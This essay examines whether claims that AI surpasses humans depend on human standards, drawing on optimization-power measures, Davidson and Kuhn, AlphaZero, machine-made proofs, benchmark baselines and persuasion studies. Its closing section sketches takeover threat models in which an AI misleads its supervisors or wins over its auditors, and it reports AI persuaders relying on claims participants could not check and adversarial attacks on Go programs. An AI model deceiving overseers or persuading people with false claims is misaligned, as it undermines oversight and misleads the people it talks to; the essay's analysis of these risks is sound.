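We can't observe what an agent wants directly, so we have to infer it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A critic can object that goals exist only for an observer who takes this stance, so the agent's "own" standard is one that we have given it. A reader made a related objection to Yudkowsky's measure, that we might explain any behaviour as the pursuit of *some* goal if we put no limit on the goals we consider. For instance, a stone in a field could count as succeeding perfectly at the goal of staying where it is.

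Yudkowsky answers that we should attribute a goal only if it helps us predict what will happen. One test is whether mentioning the goal shortens our description of events. Recording all ten lamps every evening for 100 evenings, at one bit per lamp, takes 1,000 bits. If an agent always turns on the first eight, we might use 50 bits to describe its goal and two bits an evening for the other lamps, for a total of 250. If the lamps were random, we would have to invent a new goal to match each evening's pattern, and the description would be no shorter than the full record.

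The length of the message depends on the language we use, but with enough evidence we can overcome a poor choice of language. Leike and Hutter point out that in prediction, a change of reference machine adds only a limited number of errors. In a clumsy language, describing the agent's goal might take an extra 1,000 bits. The message would then be longer than the record after 100 evenings, but after 1,000 evenings it would take 3,050 bits against the record's 10,000. When we rank two agents, however, we can't determine which reference machine to use, no matter how much evidence we have about them.

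A brief description doesn't prove that there is a goal, since a timer could light the same eight lamps every evening. If we unplug one lamp, a timer will leave it dark, but an agent that wants it lit may plug it back in. In other cases, we need the goal to predict the outcome because we can't predict the details. For example, it is much easier to predict that Deep Blue will win a game than to predict its moves. A goal adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity about a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

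Bedau would say that successful prediction isn't enough to establish a real goal, because a real goal requires a being that benefits from reaching it. Optimization power can be high without any such being, so a high score doesn't show that success is good for anyone.

Our evidence can also fit more than one goal. An agent that turns on eight lamps every winter evening might want light, or it might want the heat they give off. We may not find out which until a warm evening, and until then we don't know which goal to score it by. We may also be too quick to assume that its goals resemble ours. Donald Davidson even argued that we can't interpret a creature at all unless we find it largely reasonable by our own standards. But if we guess that the agent wants light and it wants heat, we are wrong, so its goals aren't simply whatever we say they are.

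Some things have no consistent goals. Yudkowsky mentions genes that beat one another in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. We can't rank their outcomes from better to worse, so they have no optimization power. But an agent can cycle through choices and still have consistent goals. Another reader describes a prisoner whose jailer offers him food, water or a good book every few hours. He may choose each in turn because his needs change, as when he has eaten and is no longer hungry.

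### When an agent's goals change

Suppose an agent wants as many of ten lamps on as possible and turns on nine. Of the 1,024 possible outcomes, eleven are at least this good, so it scores log₂(1,024/11), or about 6.5 bits. Its goal then reverses, and it turns off every lamp. No other outcome is as good by its new ordering, so it scores 10 bits. By its old ordering, this outcome is the worst possible and would score 0.

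If we judge the agent at each point by the goal it had then, its score has risen from 6.5 bits to 10. By its old goal, its score has fallen from 6.5 to 0, and by its new goal, it has risen from almost 0 to 10. The critic may take this as proof that "better by the agent's own goals" has no definite meaning.

The three comparisons are compatible because they measure different things. The agent hit a smaller target the second time, and it left the room darker. It may also be as good at turning lamps on as before, like Plato's guard who keeps his skill when he becomes a thief. To call it simply "better", we would have to say which goal we mean. The scores don't determine which goal the agent *should* have, but none of them depends on what humans want.

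An agent that can change its goals after acting poses a more serious problem, because it could adopt whatever just happened as its goal and score 10 bits every time, much like an agent that controls its own rewards. To prevent this, we have to score it by the goals it had before it acted. Yudkowsky requires that an agent's supposed preferences help us predict outcomes in advance, and he notes that most things we usefully call optimizers have preferences that outlast our repeated observations of them. If an agent's goals changed between every action and its result, we couldn't score it at all.

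Adopting easier goals doesn't raise an agent's optimization power either, though it can make the agent more content. If the agent that wanted eight lamps on decided to care only about the tenth lamp being off, it might be satisfied every evening, but its optimization power would fall from 8 bits to 1.

Agents can also change their methods so much that they seem to have changed their goals. A reader suggested to Yudkowsky that optimization is fundamentally different when an agent's understanding of the world changes along with its plans. Yudkowsky replied that people who dig miles underground for geothermal energy to light their homes want the same thing candle-makers wanted, though they use parts of nature that candle-makers didn't know about. A candle-maker who knew nothing about electricity could still see that an electric light made the room brighter.

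## Improvement that humans cannot recognise

A candle-maker could see that an electric light was brighter than a candle. But humans may be unable to tell when some minds are better than others, just as a dog watching two people play chess can't tell who is the better player, even if one of them wins every game.

Critics who say that nothing surpasses humans except by a human standard may mean that there are no facts about superiority beyond our standards, or that there could be such facts but humans couldn't discover them. The example of the chess players shows that these claims differ, because what the dog can learn has no effect on who plays better. A critic who starts from the limits of human knowledge therefore needs another premise to conclude that there are no such facts.

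### From "nobody could tell" to "there is no fact"

In the 1920s and 1930s, the logical positivists, a movement of philosophers centred on Vienna, defended verificationism, the view that a statement about the world is meaningful only if some possible observation would count for or against it. A critic can combine this view with the claim that humans couldn't find evidence of a superiority they were unable to recognise. It would follow that claims of such superiority are meaningless and so state no fact.

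This argument depends on what "could" means. If "could" covers only what people can do with their present methods, the positivists' principle is false. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that we would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within thirty years astronomers were working it out from starlight, and the stars had contained hydrogen before anyone could detect it. If "could" also covers better instruments, longer study and help from other minds, the principle is more plausible, but it is no longer clear that a mind's superiority would escape us, because a third mind might test the other two and tell us the result.

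The critic also has to explain why the evidence must be available to *humans*. If we replace humans with dogs, the same reasoning implies that there is no fact about which of two people plays better chess.

A proof can be valid even if nobody ever learns that it is. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that one of its models had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which much of physics relies on, has a sound mathematical basis. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. If the committee gave up halfway, people might never know whether the proof worked, but that would not change whether each step follows from what came before.

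### Could we recognise a wholly alien mind?

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, gives the critic a different argument by attacking the idea that other people might have wholly different conceptual schemes, or systems of categories for organising experience. He assumes that two speakers share a scheme if we can translate between their languages, so a wholly alien scheme would need a language that we couldn't translate at all.

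Davidson agrees that there are no untranslatable languages, but he rejects the quick argument that any evidence that we can't interpret an activity is also evidence that it isn't speech. He objects that to argue this way is simply to decree that a language must be translatable.

Instead, he asks what would make an untranslatable activity a language. It might organise the world, but then its speakers would have to sort things that we can pick out too, just as someone who organises a closet arranges the shoes and shirts in it. Or its sentences might fit all the possible evidence. Davidson thinks this just means that they are true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable". He doubts that we understand this combination, because we explain what makes a foreign sentence true by translating it, as when we say that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

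We can understand a partial failure of translation only against a background of agreement. Suppose a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, a similar boat with its smaller mast further back. We would probably decide that he uses the word differently, not that he is wrong about the mast. We have to work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time. Davidson argues that we can begin only by assuming that they mostly believe what we think is true, so to understand others "we must count them right in most matters".

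If he is right, we could never identify something as a thinker while finding it wrong about almost everything. This is a problem for claims to have found a wholly alien mind, but not for claims to have found a better one. Suppose a visitor makes 1,000 claims that we can translate, and we already agree with 950 of them. Over the next ten years, experiments show that the visitor was right about 45 of the other 50. We could understand the visitor because we agreed with it about so much, and we would still have learned that it knew more than we did. Two minds can also agree about nearly everything and differ greatly in skill. A grandmaster and a beginner at the same board agree about where the pieces are and how they move, but only the grandmaster sees the forced win.

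Davidson considers whether a chain of translators could lead to a mind entirely beyond us. We might translate Saturnian, and Saturnians might translate Plutonian, although we couldn't translate Plutonian ourselves. He replies that if a Saturnian seemed to say he was translating Plutonian, we would start to wonder whether we had understood him. This doubt is a good reason to be cautious about crediting the Plutonian with thoughts, but it doesn't show that the Plutonian has none.

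Thomas Nagel made a related objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), where he imagined a world in which nobody developed mentally beyond the age of nine. People there could never understand general relativity, but they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to understand. Davidson could answer that translation fails only partially here, because a nine-year-old can translate most of what a physicist says. Even so, the physicist would know far more than the child.

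Davidson says that we don't give up objective truth when we give up the idea of conceptual schemes, "quite the contrary", so he isn't claiming that truth depends on us.

### Different sciences, and progress without a goal

Even if we could understand alien thinkers, we might be unable to rank their science against ours. In *Extraterrestrial Science*, Rescher argues that intelligent beings needn't develop natural science at all, and that any science they do develop depends on their biology, society and physical make-up. He concludes that we must presume that the science of remote aliens, like that of our own remote future, is beyond our understanding.

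If Rescher is right, alien science may differ from ours without being a later stage of it. Suppose intelligent creatures live in a dark ocean and sense pressure and electrical fields. They might have an excellent theory of currents and no astronomy. It would then make no sense to ask whether their science as a whole is more advanced than ours.

Other writers expect more overlap. *Xenology*, a study of possible extraterrestrial life, describes the astronomer Gindilis's idea of "nonintersecting systems of knowledge", but also the common assumption that aliens who share our universe must face similar problems, so their science should be comprehensible to us. When two sciences deal with the same thing, we can compare their results on it without comparing the sciences as a whole. If the ocean creatures predict the height of tomorrow's tide to the nearest millimetre and we miss by ten centimetres,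 they are better at predicting tides, even if we can't follow their theory.

Success doesn't require a theory. Literary Hub's *What If Aliens Don’t Actually Do Science?* raises the possibility that star travel could be a craft like sword making, which smiths practised for centuries without understanding the chemistry of steel. A visitor who had crossed the galaxy this way would be better than us at space travel, but perhaps worse at physics.

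In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn proposed that science progresses away from primitive beginnings, not towards a complete and true account of nature. He compared this with Darwin's theory, which explained how organisms became more elaborate without a goal. In a 1969 postscript, he added that later theories are generally better at solving puzzles. He thought an uncommitted observer could usually tell which of two theories came later by comparing, for example, how accurate their predictions are and how many problems they solve.

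We can measure this kind of progress from the starting point, as Lenski's team does when it compares evolved bacteria with a frozen ancestor. It needn't be progress in every respect. Chemists once believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, and Kuhn noted that their theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. The chemistry that replaced it explained far more, but at first could not explain this. In Kuhn's account, communities of specialists judge which puzzles matter most. Their interests therefore affect how we rank the two theories overall, but not whether either theory correctly predicts the weight of a burnt metal.

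Davidson objects to Kuhn's claim that scientists on either side of a revolution "live in different worlds". He points out that Kuhn describes the old science well in modern language. But Kuhn's account of progress doesn't depend on the two sides being unable to understand each other. If anything, we can compare their success more easily when we understand both.

### A queen move and four grandmasters

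We can often confirm that someone has succeeded without knowing how they did it. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they can quickly check that 83 × 97 is correct. Someone who produced such answers in seconds would be better than us at factoring, even if we never learned the method.

Chess provides a similar check. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human supervision, and plays better than any person. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) examines whether AlphaZero used ideas that people lacked, and whether people could learn them.

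They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo rating points apart, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with weaker lines it had considered. They then looked for a pattern in the program's internal activity that was consistently stronger or weaker along the chosen line. They treated each such pattern as a candidate concept that might explain the choice.

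Many candidates were too specific to one position or already familiar to humans, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. In the first stage, they tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared the results with those from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

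In the second stage, they compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the program's internal activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. At these rates, about 24 of every 1,000 candidates would pass the first stage and 17 or 18 both stages.

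Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and took another test. All four improved. In one position, most players would continue their attack by capturing a pawn or piece with the rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board.

The researchers tested only four players and measured how often they found AlphaZero's moves, not whether they won more games. The first stage also discarded any concept that the earlier program couldn't learn well enough, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's chess is permanently beyond people. But people already knew from AlphaZero's results that it was the better player, without having to learn these concepts.

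### Judging moves and judging results

A grandmaster who judged AlphaZero's queen move before seeing the rest of the game might have marked it down. David Silver and Richard Sutton, who research learning by trial and error, think training AI systems on human judgements generally has this problem. Antonelli (2025), in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience*, quotes their chapter of that name. They use "human prejudgement" to mean an expert deciding whether an agent's action is good without measuring its consequences, and say relying on it usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on the agent's performance.

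Suppose that in some chess position move A wins 50 per cent of games, move B 55 per cent and move C 60 per cent. An expert prefers B and considers C a blunder. An agent that learns from the expert's ratings will settle on B however long it trains, while an agent that learns from the results of games can discover C.

This ceiling can be above the level of human play. People can recognise a good answer that they couldn't have found, as with the factors of 8,051, so an agent trained on their judgements may still surpass them. It stops improving once the judges can no longer tell better from worse. Silver and Sutton's claim makes sense only if some strategies are better than the ones experts approve of. That counts against the view that superiority depends on human *approval*. It doesn't quite count against premise 3, which concerns what humans value, because the expert who dislikes move C may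 still care very much about winning.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) gives an observer a larger role. It defines a system as open-ended, roughly, if the system keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable to an observer. The products are novel if they become harder to predict from what the observer has already seen, which rules out a film that repeats for ever. They are learnable if seeing more of them improves the observer's predictions, which rules out television static.

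Suppose a chess program goes through fifty versions. After studying the first ten, an expert predicts 60 per cent of version 20's moves but only 40 per cent of version 50's. After studying the first forty, she predicts 55 per cent of version 50's moves. If this pattern continues, the program is open-ended for her. A beginner might predict 20 per cent of version 50's moves however many versions he studies. He isn't learning from them, so the program isn't open-ended for him.

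This seems to bring back the human judge whom Silver and Sutton wanted to remove. But version 50 can still beat version 40 after the beginner, or even the expert, has stopped learning. The definition concerns whether the program's games keep surprising and teaching someone, not whether the program keeps improving. Hughes and colleagues say that open-endedness becomes objective once we fix the observer, much as relative fitness has a definite value once we name the rival and the conditions. They leave open whether all reasonable observers would agree. They also suggest that language models could judge novelty and learnability, so the observer needn't be human.

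### What a proof checker leaves open

Mathematics has a check on results that requires even less understanding than a chess match. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that they covered 372 families of results, including solutions to hundreds of open questions. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

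Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts have proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A person who can't follow such a proof can still use Lean to check that it is valid. Human readers have to check the other results, and they have already found mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on.

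A Lean check covers only the formal version of a theorem. In September, OpenAI released both a paper and a Lean proof for a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two didn't match. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. But a computer that checks only the Lean version can't detect the mismatch.

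A proof checker such as Lean also cannot determine which theorems are worth proving. A simple program could produce far more theorems than Euler without being a better mathematician. It could print a million true sums, such as 4,172 + 9 = 4,181, and Lean could verify every one.

The Association for Human Mathematics objected to OpenAI's release, saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026) replies in *The Mathocalypse* by imagining G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those bizarre new identities. Hardy came to prize the identities although he hadn't requested them, so a result can have merit even if nobody asked for it.

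Peter Woit's *Slopocalypse* raises an objection that is harder to answer. Mathematicians earn credit by solving open problems, he says, but this is only a proxy for new understanding, which is what matters. The proxy works fairly well for people, because someone who solves a hard problem usually learns something and can explain it to others, but a machine can solve one without any person learning anything. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved but considered the paper unintelligible.

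If theorems are worth proving because they give people understanding, a valid proof that nobody can follow achieves little. That standard depends on what humans value, and a machine that did badly by it could still be far better than us at finding valid proofs. But mathematicians also value theorems for what they lead to, and they can be wrong about that for decades. Infobae reports that some mathematicians suspect the model came up with some of its questions itself, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed.

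Suppose a model picks its own questions, and one of the odd theorems it proves later makes 300 other machine-checked proofs much shorter. Someone who couldn't follow any of those proofs could still count them and compare their lengths with and without the theorem. She would have good evidence that the model had picked a fruitful question, though she might never understand why it was fruitful.

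## Claims that AI systems surpass humans

A machine can find proofs better than any mathematician without being better at mathematics as a whole or mattering more than a mathematician. People who say that AI has surpassed humans, or soon will, may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | What would make it true | Does it need a human-valued measure? |
|---|---|---|
| AI performs better on a task | Better results by the task's condition of success | No |
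| AI has greater general ability | A lead across many abilities | Sometimes, if people choose or weight the abilities by what they care about |
| AI would prevail in competition | Beating human opponents under stated conditions | No |
| AI has greater worth | Mattering more morally | It needs some standard of value, though perhaps not a human one |

All four claims compare AI systems with humans on measures that humans chose, but the critic's objection is strong only where a claim also depends on what humans value.

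### Who took the test, and how

In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, had beaten university students at a memory test. Numerals flashed on a touchscreen, then white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in numerical order. When five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second, Ayumu got roughly 80 per cent of the trials right and the students about 40 per cent.

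Ayumu had practised the task far more than the students. Two years later, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that people who practised it could match him. Ayumu was still better at the task than those students were when they were tested, but the result no longer supports the claim that chimpanzees have better memories of this kind than humans.

Claims that AI systems surpass humans often leave out details such as which humans they are being compared with. Researchers usually test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses "superhuman" for performance above the average human accuracy on such a test. In chess, the word usually means beating the world champion.

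*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined earlier claims of this kind. By then, the best systems had overtaken the human scores on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a well-known test of language understanding. But on almost every task, the systems had answered every question while the humans had answered only a sample, in one case about 3 per cent of the questions. The people who set the human score on one reading task earned $3.60 an hour, which may have been too little to motivate their best work. Some of the official answers were also wrong or ambiguous.

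The tasks also differed in how people's answers were combined. On one, the human score was an average of individual scores, while on most others, several people voted on each answer. Suppose five people each get 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent. Their average score is 80 per cent, but the majority answer is right about 94 per cent of the time. A machine that gets 90 per cent right would score higher than each of the five people but lower than their majority vote.

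Small samples make comparisons less certain even when everyone answers the same questions. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) gave 40 questions about maintaining industrial equipment to nine people and 29 language models. The people averaged 45 per cent, and the best of them scored 67.5 per cent. Seven models scored higher, the top one 80 per cent. But with only 40 questions, luck could explain the gap, and no model was significantly better than the best person, though six were significantly better than the human average.

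Comparisons of AI models with people often have methodological flaws. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Kevin Wei and others that found small or convenience samples of people, different questions for people and models, and no estimates of uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for developers to report how many people took part, how they were recruited, their qualifications and the resources they could use.

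Romero and colleagues want to replace the "average human" with a scale based on the whole world's population. If a fraction p of all people would succeed at a question, its difficulty is

L = −log_B(p)

where B is a base that they estimate separately for each ability. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. A system's level would then tell us roughly how rare its ability is among people.

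No one has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues use a language model to estimate how everyone would do, based on the results of the people who took the test. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of smaller groups within it, and the best version made small errors. That is encouraging, but it doesn't test how well the method predicts the results of people outside the existing samples. If the model's estimates are wrong for people who rarely take such tests, the human baseline will be wrong too.

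Decisions about practice, pay and sampling determine which humans we compare with the machine, and under what conditions. Someone could make all these decisions without caring whether anybody is good at the task.

### Is it 62.7 per cent or 99.9?

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the ARC test that grew out of Chollet's work, puts a player into an unfamiliar game without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 per cent in one setup and 99.9 per cent in another.

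The setups differ in their harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. The harness matters more than the model's reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than its best score in the Standard harness.

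OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerned an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent to Sol's 7.8, which is still a very large improvement.

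It isn't obvious which harness compares models with people more fairly. People remember what they tried a minute ago without writing it down, so a harness that discards a model's earlier reasoning may handicap the model. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage under the Standard conditions, which also let ARC Prize compare different companies' models on equal terms.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favour testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit the awkward result that the intelligence we attribute to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

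ARC Prize measured human performance on these games by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it didn't select for skill at puzzles. For each level, it took the median number of actions among the people who finished. In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than that median on 96 per cent of levels.

Suppose five people try a level. Two give up, and the others finish in 20, 30 and 40 actions, so the baseline is 30. A model that takes 28 actions beats the baseline and four of the five people, but not the best person. ARC Prize also reports that humans can solve every game, but this doesn't mean any one person can solve them all.

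Astra therefore now needs fewer actions than the typical successful player, at least with OpenAI's own features switched on. People are still much cheaper. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost nearly $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its participants about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

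### A superiority that people may not welcome

Many people would object to a machine that is better than humans at changing people's minds, though few would object to one that is better at puzzles.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. For most of these conversations, participants rated their agreement with a political policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a person or an AI system.

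The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research each, and could win up to £1,000 for the best results. The AI systems still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours practising against the AI system and studying what it would have said in their place, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

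The AI systems replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

Whether AI is better at persuasion or only types faster depends on the task. Speed is part of the skill of changing someone's mind in an online chat, as it is in a race, but the study found no difference in how well AI and humans used fifty words. Hackenburg and colleagues think AI's advantage comes from the number of checkable claims it makes, about 37 in a conversation, compared with 12 when its speed and length were limited. Making more claims counts as better here only because it changed people's opinions more.

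The AI systems might not count as better persuaders if a good persuader should leave people with true beliefs. The number of claims predicted persuasion more closely than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. The difference of 14 or 15 pence would be the same whether donors were glad of the increase or resented it.

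A critic can correctly answer that charities and political campaigns value persuasion, so the permissive version of premise 3, which requires only that somebody cares, allows this superiority. But the ranking was based on changes in people's answers and the money they gave, so it would have been the same even if everyone had wanted the debaters to win.

The lead also shrinks with time. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, so the AI systems were only slightly ahead. After about four and a half months, neither the AI system nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

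### Are humans general?

A system can outperform people at puzzles and persuasion and still have less general ability than they do, unless LeCun is right that human generality is an illusion. He and Hassabis publicly argued about that claim in December 2025.

LeCun thought we seem general to ourselves only because we can't imagine most of the problems we would fail at. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that humans had invented chess at all, along with modern science and jumbo jets.

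LeCun answered with a counting argument. A device with n inputs, each on or off, can receive 2ⁿ patterns, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) ways to sort those patterns into two groups. With three inputs, there are 256 ways. With a million inputs, about the number of fibres in an optic nerve, a brain could represent only a vanishingly small fraction of the ways. He added that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, since he objected to people using "general" to mean "human-level".

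Humans can be extremely narrow compared with every possible problem-solver, which is LeCun's comparison, and still be extremely broad compared with the other things we know of, which is Hassabis's. Both views allow for a machine that is broader than humans, and LeCun has said that he expects machines eventually to surpass humans in every area where humans are intelligent.

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that a claim of general ability is undefined until we specify the tasks, how often each comes up, how we score them and what resources the system may use. The term "human-level" doesn't specify these, because people differ greatly in education, culture and tools. He also argues that a tiny change in the mixture of tasks can mean a system no longer counts as an AGI.

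A small change in the tasks can determine whether a system qualifies for the label, but it has little effect on the system's measured ability. Suppose a system needs an average score of 0.90 to qualify and gets exactly that. If 1 per cent of its tasks are replaced by ones on which it scores 0, its average may fall to 0.891, which is too low to qualify. But when every score lies between 0 and 1, changing 1 per cent of the tasks can't move the average by more than 0.01, so a system that leads humans by 0.20 keeps nearly all of its lead.

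Burnell and colleagues propose a profile of a system's abilities instead of a single score. They divide thinking into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and ask what percentage of a sample of adults the system outperforms in each. They suggest that a system above the median in all ten matches the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample.

A system just above the median in each of the ten faculties outperforms about half of people in each one, but it could be a different half each time. If people's scores in the faculties were independent, the system would outperform only about one person in 1,024 in all ten. Even a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would lose to nearly 10 per cent of people in at least one. People's abilities tend to go together, so the real figures would be less extreme. Still, a system can outperform most people in each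 faculty even if most people outperform it in at least one.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a machine's skill at one thing is good evidence of its skill at others, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). Models did substantially worse on simple arithmetic questions when researchers at Apple added irrelevant details, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small. Later models may not make that mistake, but the study shows why we can't assume that a model with a high score on a test can solve all similar problems.

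Mitchell also points out that tests for people are designed on the assumption that the test-taker hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. A worker has to see how the separate tasks in a job fit together and adapt when something unexpected happens, so a machine could beat an accountant at every task on a list and still do the accountant's job worse.

### Vallor's question to Bengio

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio defines superhuman AI as AI that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks." At a conference in September 2023, Vallor asked him how a machine without empathy could be superhuman.

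Vallor thinks the definition treats a human being as a versatile machine for completing tasks. She argues that if outperforming people at tasks were enough, silicon "superhumans" would have existed since the Second World War, when the British computer Colossus broke codes faster than people could. Bengio could reply that codebreaking is one task, not a vast array, but Vallor thinks adding tasks only makes the machine more versatile. She also asks whether everything a person does is a task. A parent playing with a child isn't looking for the most efficient solution to a problem, and someone who treats play that way is doing it wrong.

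Bengio responded by asking Vallor whether she thought her brain was a machine, and why a silicon machine couldn't perform the same computations. This didn't answer her question. Vallor accepts that brains might turn out to be biological computers, but argues that even so, people do far more than the systems Bengio calls superhuman.

A better reply is that a definition of superhuman AI doesn't have to define what a human being is. A doctor who measures how much air a patient can breathe out isn't claiming that lung capacity is all there is to the patient. Similarly, Bengio's definition covers only the abilities relevant to his warnings, without implying that people are nothing more than those abilities.

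This reply does not answer two of Vallor's points. First, some activities have no agreed condition of success, so "better than humans at everything humans do" may never have a clear meaning, however good machines become. Second, people who constantly hear that machines are superhuman may come to think less of whatever machines lack. This could happen even if every comparison behind the word "superhuman" is accurate.

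### Beating the champion and losing to the amateur

Darwin's letters to Hooker suggest that we can see who wins a competition without agreeing on which abilities count. In the board game Go, the question of whether humans or programs were better seemed settled by 2017, when a program had beaten the best human players.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs to defeat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person. The attacking programs won more than 97 per cent of their games, even when KataGo had enough computing time to play at a superhuman level. Yet human amateurs easily beat the attacking programs. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, then learned to beat top Go programs without a computer's help during the game.

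The attackers beat KataGo, KataGo beats the amateurs, and the amateurs beat the attackers, so winning at Go is nontransitive. KataGo is still better at Go than any human in the sense that it would beat nearly any opponent who hasn't prepared for its weakness, but not in the sense that no human can beat it.

In 2024, some of the same researchers tested three kinds of defence, including training a program against the attacks and giving it a different design. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none held up against newly trained attackers. An effective defence may still be possible, but the results show that a program can play far above human level for years and still have a weakness that its ordinary games don't reveal.

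Competition outside a board game depends even more on the conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI system can persuade only people it can reach, and that lack of access to messaging services, limited attention and settled opinions may all hinder persuasion. A candidate with the more persuasive chatbot could still lose an election to one voters already know. A claim that AI would prevail over humans therefore has to specify the contest, the opponents and what each side can use, just as a claim about relative fitness has to specify a rival and an environment.

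### What arguments about danger need

Some people warn that AI systems could take control from humans. The warning depends on the claim that a system could do certain things, such as breaking into computers, misleading its supervisors or making long-term plans, well enough to overcome those who tried to stop it. It also depends on there being some reason to think that the system would do them. Neither point requires calling the system "superior", so a critic could not refute the warning by showing that the word has no meaning apart from human values.

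Neither claim involves admiring the system. Vallor, who rejects the word "superhuman", agrees with Bengio that unpredictable AI in defence systems and critical infrastructure is dangerous and needs much better control. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a danger that involves only persuasion, in which a system with harmful aims wins over its auditors. The system's lack of empathy would not reduce that danger.

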